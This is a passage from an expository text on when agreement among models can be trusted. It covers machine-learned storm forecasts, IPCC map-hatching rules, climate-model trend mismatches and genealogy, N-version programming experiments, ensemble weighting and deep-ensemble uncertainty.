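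FGN, another machine-learned model from Google DeepMind, forecast storm position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms compared in 2025. But it underestimated peak winds and had too little spread, while ECMWF's ensemble had too much spread in wind speed for much of the forecast. A user could reasonably have preferred FGN for deciding where to evacuate while distrusting its range for wind speed.

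These storms were rare, but Chalumeau and colleagues did not select them for being stronger than those in the training data. In 2025 Sun and colleagues did test stronger storms, using FourCastNet, an earlier model than FourCastNet 3. They removed all cyclones of Category 3 and above from its training data and then had it forecast Category 5 storms. It forecast global weather about as accurately as before, but it could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, which suggests that it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. For record-breaking weather more generally, Chalumeau and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which physical models forecast better than machine-learned ones.

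Sun and colleagues tested single forecasts, so their experiment shows that errors grow on unseen storms but not whether an ensemble's spread would have widened too. Training on past weather does not ensure that it would, because the training score evaluates spread only on events in the data. Forecasters can trust spread in familiar weather because they have compared it with outcomes thousands of times and corrected their ensembles when the two differed. They have no such record for a storm stronger than any they have scored, and a ratio near 1 in ordinary weather does not show that spread would be reliable for such a storm.

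## What agreement among climate projections has been worth

Nobody can yet check climate projections against outcomes, so maps of the projections show how many models agree on the direction of change. But temperature, humidity and wind records now cover several decades of warming, long enough to check some of the changes the models agree on.

### How the IPCC marks agreement on its maps

The IPCC's *Atlas*, a chapter of the sixth assessment report (2021), gives two rules for maps of projected change. The simple rule depends only on the direction of change. The map shows plain colour where at least 80 per cent of the models agree on whether a quantity will rise or fall, and diagonal lines (hatching) over the colour elsewhere.

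The advanced rule also considers whether the change is large compared with natural variability. Climate scientists run each model for centuries without human influence, average the result over 20-year periods and calculate the standard deviation $\sigma_{20}$ of those averages. A model's projected change counts as significant if it exceeds

$$\gamma = \sqrt{2} \times 1.645 \times \sigma_{20} \approx 2.3\,\sigma_{20}$$

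The factor 1.645 corresponds to 90 per cent confidence. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because a change is the difference between two 20-year averages, and both vary by chance. A caption from the IPCC defines the resulting categories:

| Models whose change exceeds $\gamma$ | Models that agree on direction | Meaning | On the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% or more | 80% or more | Robust signal | Plain colour |
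| 66% or more | Under 80% | Conflicting signal | Crossed lines |
| Under 66% | Any share | No change or no robust signal | Diagonal lines |

Under the simple rule, diagonal lines therefore mean that the models differ on the direction of change, whereas under the advanced rule they mean that too few models project a change larger than natural variability. In the second case, the models may agree that little will happen. The sixth assessment applies the advanced rule to rainfall in one chapter and the simple rule in another, so readers need to check the legend.

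The thresholds for agreement are conventions. The IPCC's physical science report in the previous assessment required 90 per cent, which the *Atlas* calls too strict for rainfall. Two special reports used 66 per cent, which the *Atlas* also rejects because it would convey only weak confidence.

Each model counts equally because there is no settled method of adjusting for the code that models share. Shared code can make chance agreement much more common. If a coin toss decided the direction of change in each of 30 independent models, at least 80 per cent of them would agree in about one map square in 700. If the models instead formed five groups of six, with one toss deciding the direction for each whole group, at least 80 per cent would agree in three squares out of eight.

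### Why a wide range need not mean that models disagree

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, divided the spread in temperature projections into three parts. They fitted a smooth curve to each simulation and took the scatter around it as natural variability. Differences between the models' curves under the same emissions scenario gave the model uncertainty, and differences between the scenarios' average curves gave the scenario uncertainty. If the three are independent, their variances add up:

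$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{variability}} + \sigma^2_{\text{models}} + \sigma^2_{\text{scenarios}}$$

Most of the uncertainty in projections of global temperature comes from natural variability and model differences in the first few decades, and from the choice of scenario by the end of the century. In a region as small as the British Isles, natural variability remains important for longer.

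Suppose the three standard deviations for a region's rainfall are 6, 3 and 2 per cent, which gives a total standard deviation of 7 per cent. Differences between models account for less than a fifth of the variance, even though the total looks like serious disagreement.

In *Observed humidity trends in dry regions contradict climate models*, Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues (2024) compared simulated trends in the south-western United States from 1980 to 2020, using the models in CMIP's sixth phase and repeated runs of a single model. Trends in rainfall and humidity varied almost as much between runs of the single model as across the whole multi-model ensemble. Most of the apparent disagreement between models therefore came from weather that happened to differ between runs.

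Natural variability can produce hatching even when the models are identical. If warming raises rainfall by half the standard deviation of the chance variation in the simulated change, only 69 per cent of single runs will show an increase, and the simple rule will hatch the square. The change has to be at least 0.84 standard deviations for 80 per cent of runs to show an increase. The *Atlas* also warns that the average over a region can show a clear change even if many of its squares are hatched, because the rules apply to each small square, where chance variation is large.

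A real change can also be too uncertain to be worth forecasting. Jewson and Hawkins (2010), in *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles*, examined projections of British winter rainfall from 14 models. When they assumed a correlation of 0.75 between the models, a forecast of no change was better than the models' average until about 2025, by a standard statistical criterion. They accepted that rainfall was changing but doubted that the models could estimate the change well enough to beat a forecast that ignored it.

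### Whether the real climate falls inside the range

Climate scientists can test the spread among models against the present climate by treating many places as separate cases. Annan and Hargreaves, in *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), a blog post about their own paper, describe such a test of the models from CMIP's third phase. They used rank histograms to test the "indistinguishable" hypothesis, that observations fall among the models as if they were one more member. The fit was fairly good, though the ensemble had slightly too much spread and some modest biases. The post calls the ranges based on this hypothesis "not completely horrible", unlike those based on the "truth plus error" hypothesis, which the ensemble clearly contradicted.

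The present climate was an easy test in one respect, because the modelling groups knew it when they built and tuned their models. Local temperature trends since 1950 are a harder test, and the observed trends have fallen at the edges of the models' range more often than they should. An ensemble with enough spread for the average climate can therefore still have too little for changes in climate.

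Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, reviewed the literature on 27 historical trends. Their table gives the following counts:

| Result | Number of trends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and size right in most models | 10 | Global average temperature |
| Direction right, size wrong | 7 | Warming of the tropical atmosphere, too strong in most simulations |
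| Models and observations disagree | 6 | Humidity in dry regions |
| Uncertain | 4 | Southern hemisphere storm activity |

The models got the direction right for 17 of the 27 trends, which supports the IPCC's focus on direction. But users can't treat the counts as a success rate for other projections. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues point out that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes, and that researchers who test many variables and regions will find some by chance.

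Some discrepancies have also disappeared. The models did not simulate an apparent rise in extreme winter cold in the northern hemisphere, but that rise vanished once researchers allowed for changes in where measurements were available. CMIP's fifth-phase models failed to simulate the weakening of northern summer storms, but its sixth-phase models do simulate it. The reason may be better data on aerosols (fine particles that reflect sunlight), which the organisers supply to all groups. If so, the earlier models shared an error in their inputs.

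### Three trends at or beyond the edge

For three well-studied trends, the observations lie at the extreme end of hundreds of simulations or outside all of them.

| Trend | Observed | Simulations that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest summer day in western Europe, 1950–2022 | +3.4°C per degree of global warming | 4 of 273 |
| Part of that trend due to changing winds | +0.8°C per degree of global warming | 0 of 170 |
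| Difference in sea temperature between the western and eastern tropical Pacific, 1979–2023 | Increased | 1 of 495 |
| Water vapour pressure in the south-western United States, 1980–2020 | Fell by 0.58 to 0.81 hPa | None |

Vautard, Cattiaux and colleagues studied the first trend in 36 models in *Heat extremes in Western Europe increasing faster than simulated* (2023). To isolate the effect of changing winds, they replaced each summer day's temperature with that of another day with a similar wind pattern, after adjusting every day to the same level of global warming. Any trend left in the new series must come from changes in how often each pattern occurs. Most of that trend came from southerly flows, which bring hot air to western Europe and became 43 per cent more frequent per degree of global warming. Only one of the 170 simulations came close to that increase.

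If the observed climate were a draw from the same distribution as 170 independent runs, it would exceed all of them with a probability of 1 in 171, or 0.6 per cent. However, 101 of the 170 runs came from only three of the 32 models. If runs of the same model always gave the same answer, the probability would be 1 in 33, or 3 per cent. The true figure lies between these, so the mismatch is strong evidence of a shared error, but not quite as strong as it would be if all 170 runs were independent.

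Western Europe also attracted attention because its hottest days had warmed faster than those of any other region of the same size. In a search of the whole globe, some region will stand out by chance. Vautard and colleagues corrected for this, and the mismatch for the hottest day remained significant. They suggest that the models may underestimate how greenhouse gases change the winds, in which case the mismatch will grow as the planet warms. Another possibility they give is that the models have too little natural variability. The mismatch may then disappear by itself, though nobody knows when. Huntingford et al. (2026) still list both as possible causes. If the models have too little variability, their average projection could be right, but their spread would be too narrow.

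Other evidence is more favourable to the models. In conference slides, the climate scientist Tiffany Shaw counts the trend in European summer heatwaves since 1979 as a success. Noest, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *The role of atmospheric circulation changes in Western European warm season heat*, looked at spring, using 105 runs of two models up to 2014. The hottest days warmed as fast as observed in ten of the 50 MIROC6 runs and in none of the 55 HadGEM3 runs. The pooled share of about 10 per cent describes neither model, and it would change if one group had submitted more runs.

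Most models simulate more warming in the eastern tropical Pacific than in the west, but since 1979 the temperature difference between the warm west and the cooler east has increased. Measurement error could explain part of the mismatch between models and observations. But even at the lowest end of the observational estimates, the number of simulations that match rises only from 1 to 20 of 495 (4 per cent). The models' error may have wide effects, since Simpson, Shaw and colleagues link excessive simulated warming in the eastern Pacific to excessive warming of the whole globe.

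Humidity in dry regions is the clearest case of models agreeing on the wrong answer. Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues found that 90 per cent of simulations for the south-western United States showed vapour pressure rising by between 0.14 and 1.04 hPa. The lowest simulation showed a fall of 0.19 hPa, less than a third of the smallest fall estimated from observations. At least 95 per cent of the simulated trends were in the wrong direction, so the projected rise would easily have passed the IPCC's 80 per cent test.

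Measurement error is an unlikely explanation. Two sets of station records and a reconstruction of past weather all show the decline, and it was gradual, whereas a change of instruments would probably have caused a jump. Natural variability did reduce rainfall in the region, but the air dried more than any of the simulations would predict from the lack of rain. Simulations that used the observed sea temperatures also failed to reproduce the drying, so errors in simulated Pacific temperatures are an unlikely cause. The same mismatch appears in dry regions around the world.

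Fire risk depends on the vapour pressure deficit, the difference between the moisture that air can hold and the moisture it contains. The range of simulated trends in this deficit includes the observed trend, but only because many models simulate too much warming in the region, which offsets their failure to simulate the drying of the air. A user concerned with wildfire might therefore have missed the error in humidity. Errors within a crop model can cancel out in its simulated yield in the same way.

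A shared simplification may explain several of these failures. *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, describes a 2025 article by Shaw and Bjorn Stevens. Standard climate models assume that large-scale conditions determine the average effect of small-scale processes. In the tropics, small disturbances can grow and change the large-scale winds, but current models lack the mechanisms for this. Shaw and Stevens think that existing methods may yet explain many of the surprises, and stress that the models predicted global warming correctly.

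### When disagreement exposed the faulty models

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Zelinka and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, found values between 1.8 and 5.6°C in 27 of the newest models. Ten were above 4.5°C, the top of the range that the IPCC had previously considered likely. The main reason for the higher values was that, as the planet warmed, low clouds outside the tropics shrank or thinned more than in older models and let in more sunlight.

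As in the 1982 comparison of radiation codes, the disagreement did not show which models were wrong. Scientists needed evidence from outside the ensemble for that, and some came from the last ice age. A model that is too sensitive to added carbon dioxide should also cool too much when carbon dioxide is low and ice sheets are large. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues simulated the ice age with CESM2, an American model with a sensitivity above 5°C. The model cooled by more than 11°C, while reconstructions from fossils and sediments suggest about 6°C.

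Zhu and colleagues then replaced parts of the model's cloud code one at a time and traced much of the excess cooling to an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals in clouds. Removing the limit and calculating cloud processes in shorter time steps corrected most of the excess cooling, and the model's sensitivity fell to about 4°C.

The IPCC based its own estimate of climate sensitivity on combined evidence from physical processes, warming since the 19th century and past climates. It put the sensitivity at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. It also used such evidence to narrow its projections of global temperature, so those projections no longer give every model equal weight, although the hatching on the maps still does.

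In *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem*, Hausfather and colleagues (2022) warned that many researchers were still averaging all the models and so exaggerating future warming. They recommended leaving out models that warm implausibly fast, or reporting what happens at a given level of global warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each model reaches it.

Measuring heat trends per degree of global warming instead of per year also removes some misleading matches. When Vautard and colleagues measured western European heat per year, two runs of the Canadian model CanESM5 reached the observed trend because the whole simulated planet had warmed by about 1.7°C since 1950. Per degree of global warming, western Europe's hottest days warmed only about half as fast in this model as in reality.

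The wide range of sensitivities was a useful warning because only some groups had adopted cloud code that produced high values. If all of them had, the ice-age test would still have exposed the error, but the range would have given nobody a reason to run it.

### From agreement to truth

Many people find it natural to trust a result on which all models agree. The philosopher Wendy Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined the reasoning behind this. One version has two premises and a conclusion:

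1. At least one model in the ensemble is likely to be right about a hypothesis, for example that rainfall in a region will decrease.
2. All the models imply that the hypothesis is true.
3. The hypothesis is therefore likely to be true.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If all the models support the hypothesis, it is at least as probable as the first premise, that one of the models is right. The second premise requires all the models to agree, but the IPCC's rule does not. If 80 per cent of the models project less rain, the one that is right could be among the other 20 per cent.

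Parker considered two ways to support the first premise. The ensemble could have a good record on similar questions, or its builders could have designed it to cover all plausible ways of representing the climate. She found neither convincing for climate models. Their success in simulating past climate is weak evidence that they will be right about a much warmer one, partly because modellers used past data to tune them. Groups volunteer their models, so nobody has chosen the set to cover the plausible alternatives. The humidity trends found later show that the first premise can fail, since no simulation showed as much drying in the south-western United States as the observations did.

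A weaker argument is that agreement should at least raise our confidence. Let $H$ be the hypothesis and $A$ the event that all models support it. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid A)}{P(\text{not } H \mid A)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose that, if $H$ is false, a shared flaw makes every model support it anyway with probability $s$. The last fraction then cannot exceed $1/s$, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least $s$. With $s = 0.1$, agreement can multiply the odds of $H$ by at most 10. Someone who started at even odds could become at most 91 per cent confident in $H$, whether 5 models or 500 share the flaw.

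Parker concluded that none of the arguments she considered justified significantly more confidence in a projection just because the climate models of the time agreed on it. She did not conclude that such projections were probably false, since other evidence may support them.

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd treats this other evidence as central. In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015), she argues that agreement can confirm a result when the models share a causal core, such as the warming effect of greenhouse gases, but differ in their other assumptions. Her conditions also include separate evidence for those assumptions and a match between the models and observations, such as 20th-century warming. Agreement among such models suggests that the result comes from the shared core and not from one group's simplifications.

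The projection that the planet will warm is well supported. Laboratory measurements establish that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and models from the 1970s onwards predicted the warming that followed, although their grids and cloud formulas differed greatly. Jewson and Hawkins distrusted the spread of the models because the models shared faults, but they saw no specific reason in those faults to doubt that temperatures would rise.

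A well-supported core is not enough for every projection, however. The models' humidity projections also rest on sound shared physics, namely that air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming. But this does not determine how much water the soil and plants of a dry region can supply. The models agreed that the supply would keep pace with this increase, and it did not. Lloyd's defence therefore works only where the shared core determines the answer, or where separate evidence supports the other steps.

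In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach argues that another model's agreement adds support if it rules out a rival explanation for the earlier agreement. If all existing models have coarse grids, their shared result might be an artefact of the grid. A fine-grid model that gives the same result rules that out, but another coarse-grid model would not, even if all its code were new.

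Agreement among models can be worth more for one part of a projection than for another, as the heat trend in western Europe shows. Vautard and colleagues found that the models broadly matched observations for the part of the trend that does not depend on changing winds, though they tended to underestimate it for the hottest days. That part follows mostly from well-tested physics of heat and moisture. All 170 simulations underestimated the part due to changing winds, where theory is weaker.

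## Why separately built models make the same errors

The climate models that wrongly agreed on rising humidity came from groups in many countries. Groups can develop models independently, without copying or consulting one another. But comparing models to find errors also requires independent failures, meaning that an error in one model does not make an error in another more likely. Software engineers have tested whether independent development is enough to produce independent failures.

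### Separately written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions on the same input and uses the majority's output. With only two versions, a difference between their outputs serves as an alarm. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes systems of this kind. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways had signals turn red when two programs disagreed.

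Some engineers also proposed running two versions on many test cases and treating any output that both produced as correct. This saves the work of finding the right answers separately, but misses any error that both versions make. Interest in the method has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

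Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that uses simulated radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have caught the same mistakes in every program and missed the same ones. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

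Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255, including two cases in which eight programs failed. Programs 8 and 20, which came from different universities, failed 323 and 936 times respectively. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one, but program 20 failed in all 323 cases in which program 8 did.

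Comparing programs was still useful. In the same counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same case about 1.8 per cent of the time. This is 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07 per cent, but a second program would still have exposed at least 98 per cent of the failures. The share could be higher, because two programs that fail on the same case may give different wrong outputs.

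About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but more than one program failed on the same case only eight times. Other students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One program failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first also failed. The number of joint failures therefore depended on the rest of the program as well as on the shared mistake.

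The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one of them does not explain the result. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same mistakes as others. However, the experiment covered only one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The original article concluded that engineers who assume the programs fail independently will overestimate the combined system's reliability, but it did not reject N-version programming.

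### Cases that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if no two programmers make the same mistake. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why. They treat each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might have written to the specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on input $x$. For any one input, two programs drawn separately both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

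$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the probability under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty between inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. The variance of the environment effect plays a similar role in the random-effects model of the wheat studies.

Suppose a system receives two inputs, A and B, equally often, and each has a yes-or-no answer. One in ten programs gets A wrong, and nine in ten get B wrong.

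| | Input A | Input B | Average | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A given program fails | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Both programs fail | 1% | 81% | 41% | 25% |
| Exactly one program fails | 18% | 18% | 18% | 50% |

The programs fail together 41 per cent of the time instead of 25, and the 16-point difference is the variance of $\theta$. Disagreement also doesn't distinguish the easy input from the hard one, because the programs differ 18 per cent of the time on both. For yes-or-no answers, the chance of a difference is $2\theta(1-\theta)$, which is highest when half of the programs fail and falls as inputs get harder than that. When many wrong answers are possible, hard inputs can still cause disagreement, because the programs may give different wrong answers.

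Even small differences in difficulty between inputs matter when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 99 per cent of the inputs cause no failures in any program, and no input causes more than 10 per cent of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote would need 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, but an engineer who assumed independence would expect five to be enough.

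If most programs fail on an input, adding more programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it. For the same reason, the median of 13 crop models did worse than any single model on maize in wet conditions.

The variance term assumes that both programs come from the same population. If two teams use different methods, with failure shares $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the covariance of the shares replaces the variance. If input A is hard for the first method and easy for the second, and the reverse is true of input B, both programs fail together only 9 per cent of the time in this example. Differences in method therefore help if they change which inputs are hard. Knight and Leveson doubted that leaving diversity to chance would work, and pointed out that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them.

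### What modelling groups share

Climate and crop modelling groups are less independent than the students were, because they copy code from one another. Many climate models began when one group copied another's model, changed it and renamed it. Guan and colleagues trace many current crop and ecosystem models to a few older ones, such as CERES for crop growth and CENTURY for soil. Some of these date from the 1970s and 1980s, and their core structure has hardly changed. A mistake in the original code can pass to every copy, and users who see only the models' names may not know the models are related.

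Groups that write all their own code still take formulas from the same literature. For example, a type of formula published in 1976 is still the most common way for ecosystem and crop models to represent how dry soil limits plant growth. If it is wrong in severe droughts, separately written models that use it will be wrong in the same direction.

Models also share errors because they use common input data and are calibrated to the same harvests, as discussed earlier. Software testing can cause a related problem. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging separately written programs makes each one more reliable but can also make them less diverse. Knight and Leveson suggested that mistakes peculiar to one programmer may be the easiest to catch, which would leave the common ones in place.

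Limited computing power has a similar effect, because it forces most global climate models to use grids too coarse to resolve clouds and small storms. The groups that build these models must therefore approximate them, though they can choose different approximations.

### How to measure dependence

The most direct measure is the correlation between two models' errors. A researcher subtracts the observations from each model's output in many places or seasons, then correlates the two sets of errors. Bishop and Abramowitz proposed this for climate models in 2013, and Wallach and colleagues recommended that crop modellers try it. A high correlation means the second model adds little information, whatever the reason for the correlation.

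The correlation between two models' errors can overstate or understate how dependent the models are. As in the wheat studies, random errors in the observations make the models look more dependent than they are. A shared constant bias has the opposite effect. If both models are always 1 tonne too high, the correlation does not reflect this, because the calculation first subtracts each model's average error. A correlation measured under past conditions may also be too low for a hotter climate in which both models lack the same process.

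Researchers without suitable observations can instead measure the distance between the models' outputs. But two models that both simulate a harvest of 7 tonnes are zero distance apart whether the actual harvest was 7 tonnes or 4. Models should also become more alike as they become more accurate, so a small distance can result from accuracy as well as copying. A third approach is to trace which models inherited code from others.

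| Measure | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | Observations for many cases | May change in unfamiliar conditions |
| Output distance | Only model output | Accurate models also look alike |
| Code ancestry | Source code or development history | Related models can behave differently, and unrelated ones can share a theory |

### Family trees of climate models

Climate scientists have used all of these measures, and the results partly agree. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by their output alone, and the groups reflected much of the models' shared origins. Models from the same institution produced similar output, as did successive versions of a model and models that shared a version of the same atmospheric component.

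*On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) measured the errors of 24 models against the observed climate of the 20th century and used two methods to estimate how much separate information the ensemble contained. The 24 models held about as much information as eight independent ones, and each added model contributed less new information than the one before. Models from the same centre were only part of the cause, since there were similarities across all the models. Pennell and Reichler warned that climate predictions might be too confident as a result.

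An average error correlation of only 0.09 would reduce 24 models to an effective number of eight under the formula given earlier. This conversion is rough because Pennell and Reichler measured the information in the models' errors, whereas the formula concerns the precision of an average. Their estimate also applies to present climate, and the effective number for a projected change could be higher or lower.

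*Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) provides the most complete family tree. It traces the ancestry of 167 models, mainly through their atmosphere code, and identifies 12 main families. Three families supplied about 70 per cent of the model runs in CMIP's sixth phase, up from 52 per cent for the three largest in the fifth. Kuma and colleagues attribute this concentration partly to access to code. The American CCM family's code is public, and many European groups can use the ECMWF family's code under licence, while models whose code is kept private have few descendants. A family's size is therefore weak evidence of its quality.

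Common ancestry is a reason to suspect that models share errors, but it does not prove that they do. All six models descended from HadAM, a British model, had a climate sensitivity above the average of the sixth phase, and all five in the UCLA family were below it. But the models in the two largest families, CCM and ECMWF, were spread widely and fairly evenly around the average. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research centre, explains that each group tunes a borrowed component to work with the rest of its model, which can change the component's behaviour substantially.

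Counting model families instead of runs can change a headline figure. The models' average climate sensitivity rose by 0.47°C between the fifth and sixth phases. When Kuma and colleagues gave each branch of the family tree equal weight, in the 2022 preprint of their article, the rise shrank to 0.06°C. Much of the apparent rise may therefore have come from changes in the relative sizes of the families. However, the same weighting widened the gap between the two phases in the initial heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide.

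### Why related crop models can differ

Crop modellers found weaker links between equations and results in three comparisons that Wallach and colleagues cite, probably because groups choose different parameters and calibrate differently, as they did for the wheat growth stages. These differences do not make the models' errors independent, because calibration can shift a model's results by several days or half a tonne without adding a process that all the models lack.

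Similarity also depends on what the models simulate. Schäfer Rodrigues Silva, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing similarities in probabilistic multi-model ensembles*, compared three models from the Expert-N library. They ran each model with many plausible parameter values before calibration, since calibration can hide structural faults, and measured the distance between the resulting distributions. If $X$ and $Y$ are random draws from the two models' results, and $X'$ and $Y'$ are second draws from the same models, the squared distance is

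$$D^2 = 2E|X-Y| - E|X-X'| - E|Y-Y'|$$

The first term measures how far apart the two models' results are, and the others subtract the scatter within each model. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The models' similarity varied with the quantity simulated, so a single similarity score for two crop models can be misleading.

Shared ancestry is more visible in global yield projections. In *The optimization of model ensemble composition and size* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues combined emulators of nine crop models with 32 climate models and sorted the projected yield changes for each crop into three clusters. The projections grouped mainly by crop model. For wheat, one cluster contained EPIC-TAMU, GEPIC and PEPIC, which all derive from the model EPIC, and PROMET, which does not. These four stayed together whichever climate model supplied the weather.

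The pattern changed in a newer set of simulations with 12 crop models and five climate models, where the cluster with the largest wheat losses consisted mainly of projections driven by two climate models with high sensitivity. Li and colleagues also found that three or four crop models, chosen from different clusters, could represent the range of the whole ensemble. Using fewer models reduces computing time, but the clustering provides little evidence of accuracy because it compares projections only with one another. If all the crop models underestimate the damage from wet soil, any subset chosen this way will also underestimate it.

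### What weighting can and cannot correct

Once researchers have measured dependence, they can give related models less weight. A common formula combines independence with performance:

$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

Here $D_i$ is the distance between model $i$ and the observations, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between the outputs of models $i$ and $j$. The numerator is larger for models that match the observations well. The denominator is about 1 for a model unlike any other, and 2 for a model with one exact copy, so the model and its copy together count as one. The researcher chooses $\sigma_D$, which determines how quickly a poor match reduces the weight, and $\sigma_S$, which determines how close two models must be to count as duplicates.

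Weighting models by performance or independence can improve an ensemble. Kuma and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison by Haughton and colleagues in which weighting by performance improved the ensemble mean but made the estimate of its variance worse, while weighting by dependence improved both. But performance weights can favour a model that matches today's climate because its errors offset each other, and such a match gives no assurance about the model's response to warming. Independence weights based on output can penalise two models for agreeing when both are right, and can give too much weight to a poor model because it is unusual.

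No choice of weights can remove an error that all members share equally. Write each model's error as $c + d_i$, where $c$ is the shared error and $d_i$ the model's own. Because the weights add up to 1, the error of the weighted mean is

$$\sum_i w_i(c+d_i) = c + \sum_i w_i d_i$$

The weights affect only the second term. In the unfamiliar season described earlier, four models simulated yields between 6.0 and 6.6 tonnes, and the true yield was 4.0. Any average with positive weights lies between the lowest and highest simulated yields, so it would be at least 2 tonnes too high.

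Negative weights can produce values outside the models' range, and they can remove a shared error if its size differs between models in a consistent way. Suppose one model always simulates 10 per cent of the damage from heat and another always simulates 40 per cent. Giving the first a weight of −2 and the second a weight of 3 cancels the error exactly. But a researcher needs data on past heat damage to discover this pattern, and the weights magnify the models' other errors. If those errors are independent and equally large, their variance in the combined result is 13 times their variance in a single model.

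An early weighting scheme by Giorgi and Mearns gave more weight to climate models whose projections were close to the ensemble average. Wallach and colleagues report that this criterion was controversial and that a later version dropped it. Like removing outliers, the criterion discounts a lone model that includes a process the others lack.

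## Disagreement between machine-learning models as an alarm

Machine-learning researchers can test disagreement more thoroughly than crop modellers can, because they can train hundreds of models and score them on thousands of cases with known answers. Most of the early tests used classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into fixed categories, such as photos into cats and dogs. A neural-network classifier gives each category a probability. Its developers start with random parameter values and adjust them until the output fits examples labelled with the right category.

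### Networks that differ only in their random start

A deep ensemble is a set of copies of one neural network, each trained separately on the same data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) gave each copy different random starting values and fed it the examples in a different order. They averaged the copies' predicted probabilities and recommended five copies as a default. Training each copy on a different sample of the data made the results worse. The ensemble was less certain about inputs unlike its training data than about familiar ones.

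A deep ensemble resembles a perturbed-parameter ensemble of climate models because the members share code and differ only in parameter values. The members of a deep ensemble also share training data, so a systematic mistake in the labels affects all of them.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such uncertainty estimates stay reliable as inputs become less familiar. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, and ran similar tests on text and advertising data. Ideally, a classifier's confidence would fall as much as its accuracy, but with every method the match between the two got worse as the distortion grew. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and using five networks gave most of the benefit. A common correction, which developers fit on familiar data, worked well on that kind of data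 but much less well under strong distortion, a weakness shared by recalibrated weather forecasts.

Disagreement between the networks is only part of an ensemble's uncertainty, because each network can be uncertain by itself. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that network $i$ gives to category $k$, and $\bar{p}_k$ the average over all $n$ networks. Then

$$1-\sum_k \bar{p}_k^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big(1-\sum_k p_{ik}^2\Big) + \sum_k \text{Var}_i(p_{ik})$$

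The left side is the ensemble's uncertainty, the first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and the last term is their disagreement. If two networks both give a photo a 50 per cent chance of showing a cat, the ensemble is uncertain but the networks do not disagree. If one network is certain the photo shows a cat and the other is certain it shows a dog, the average is again 50 per cent, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

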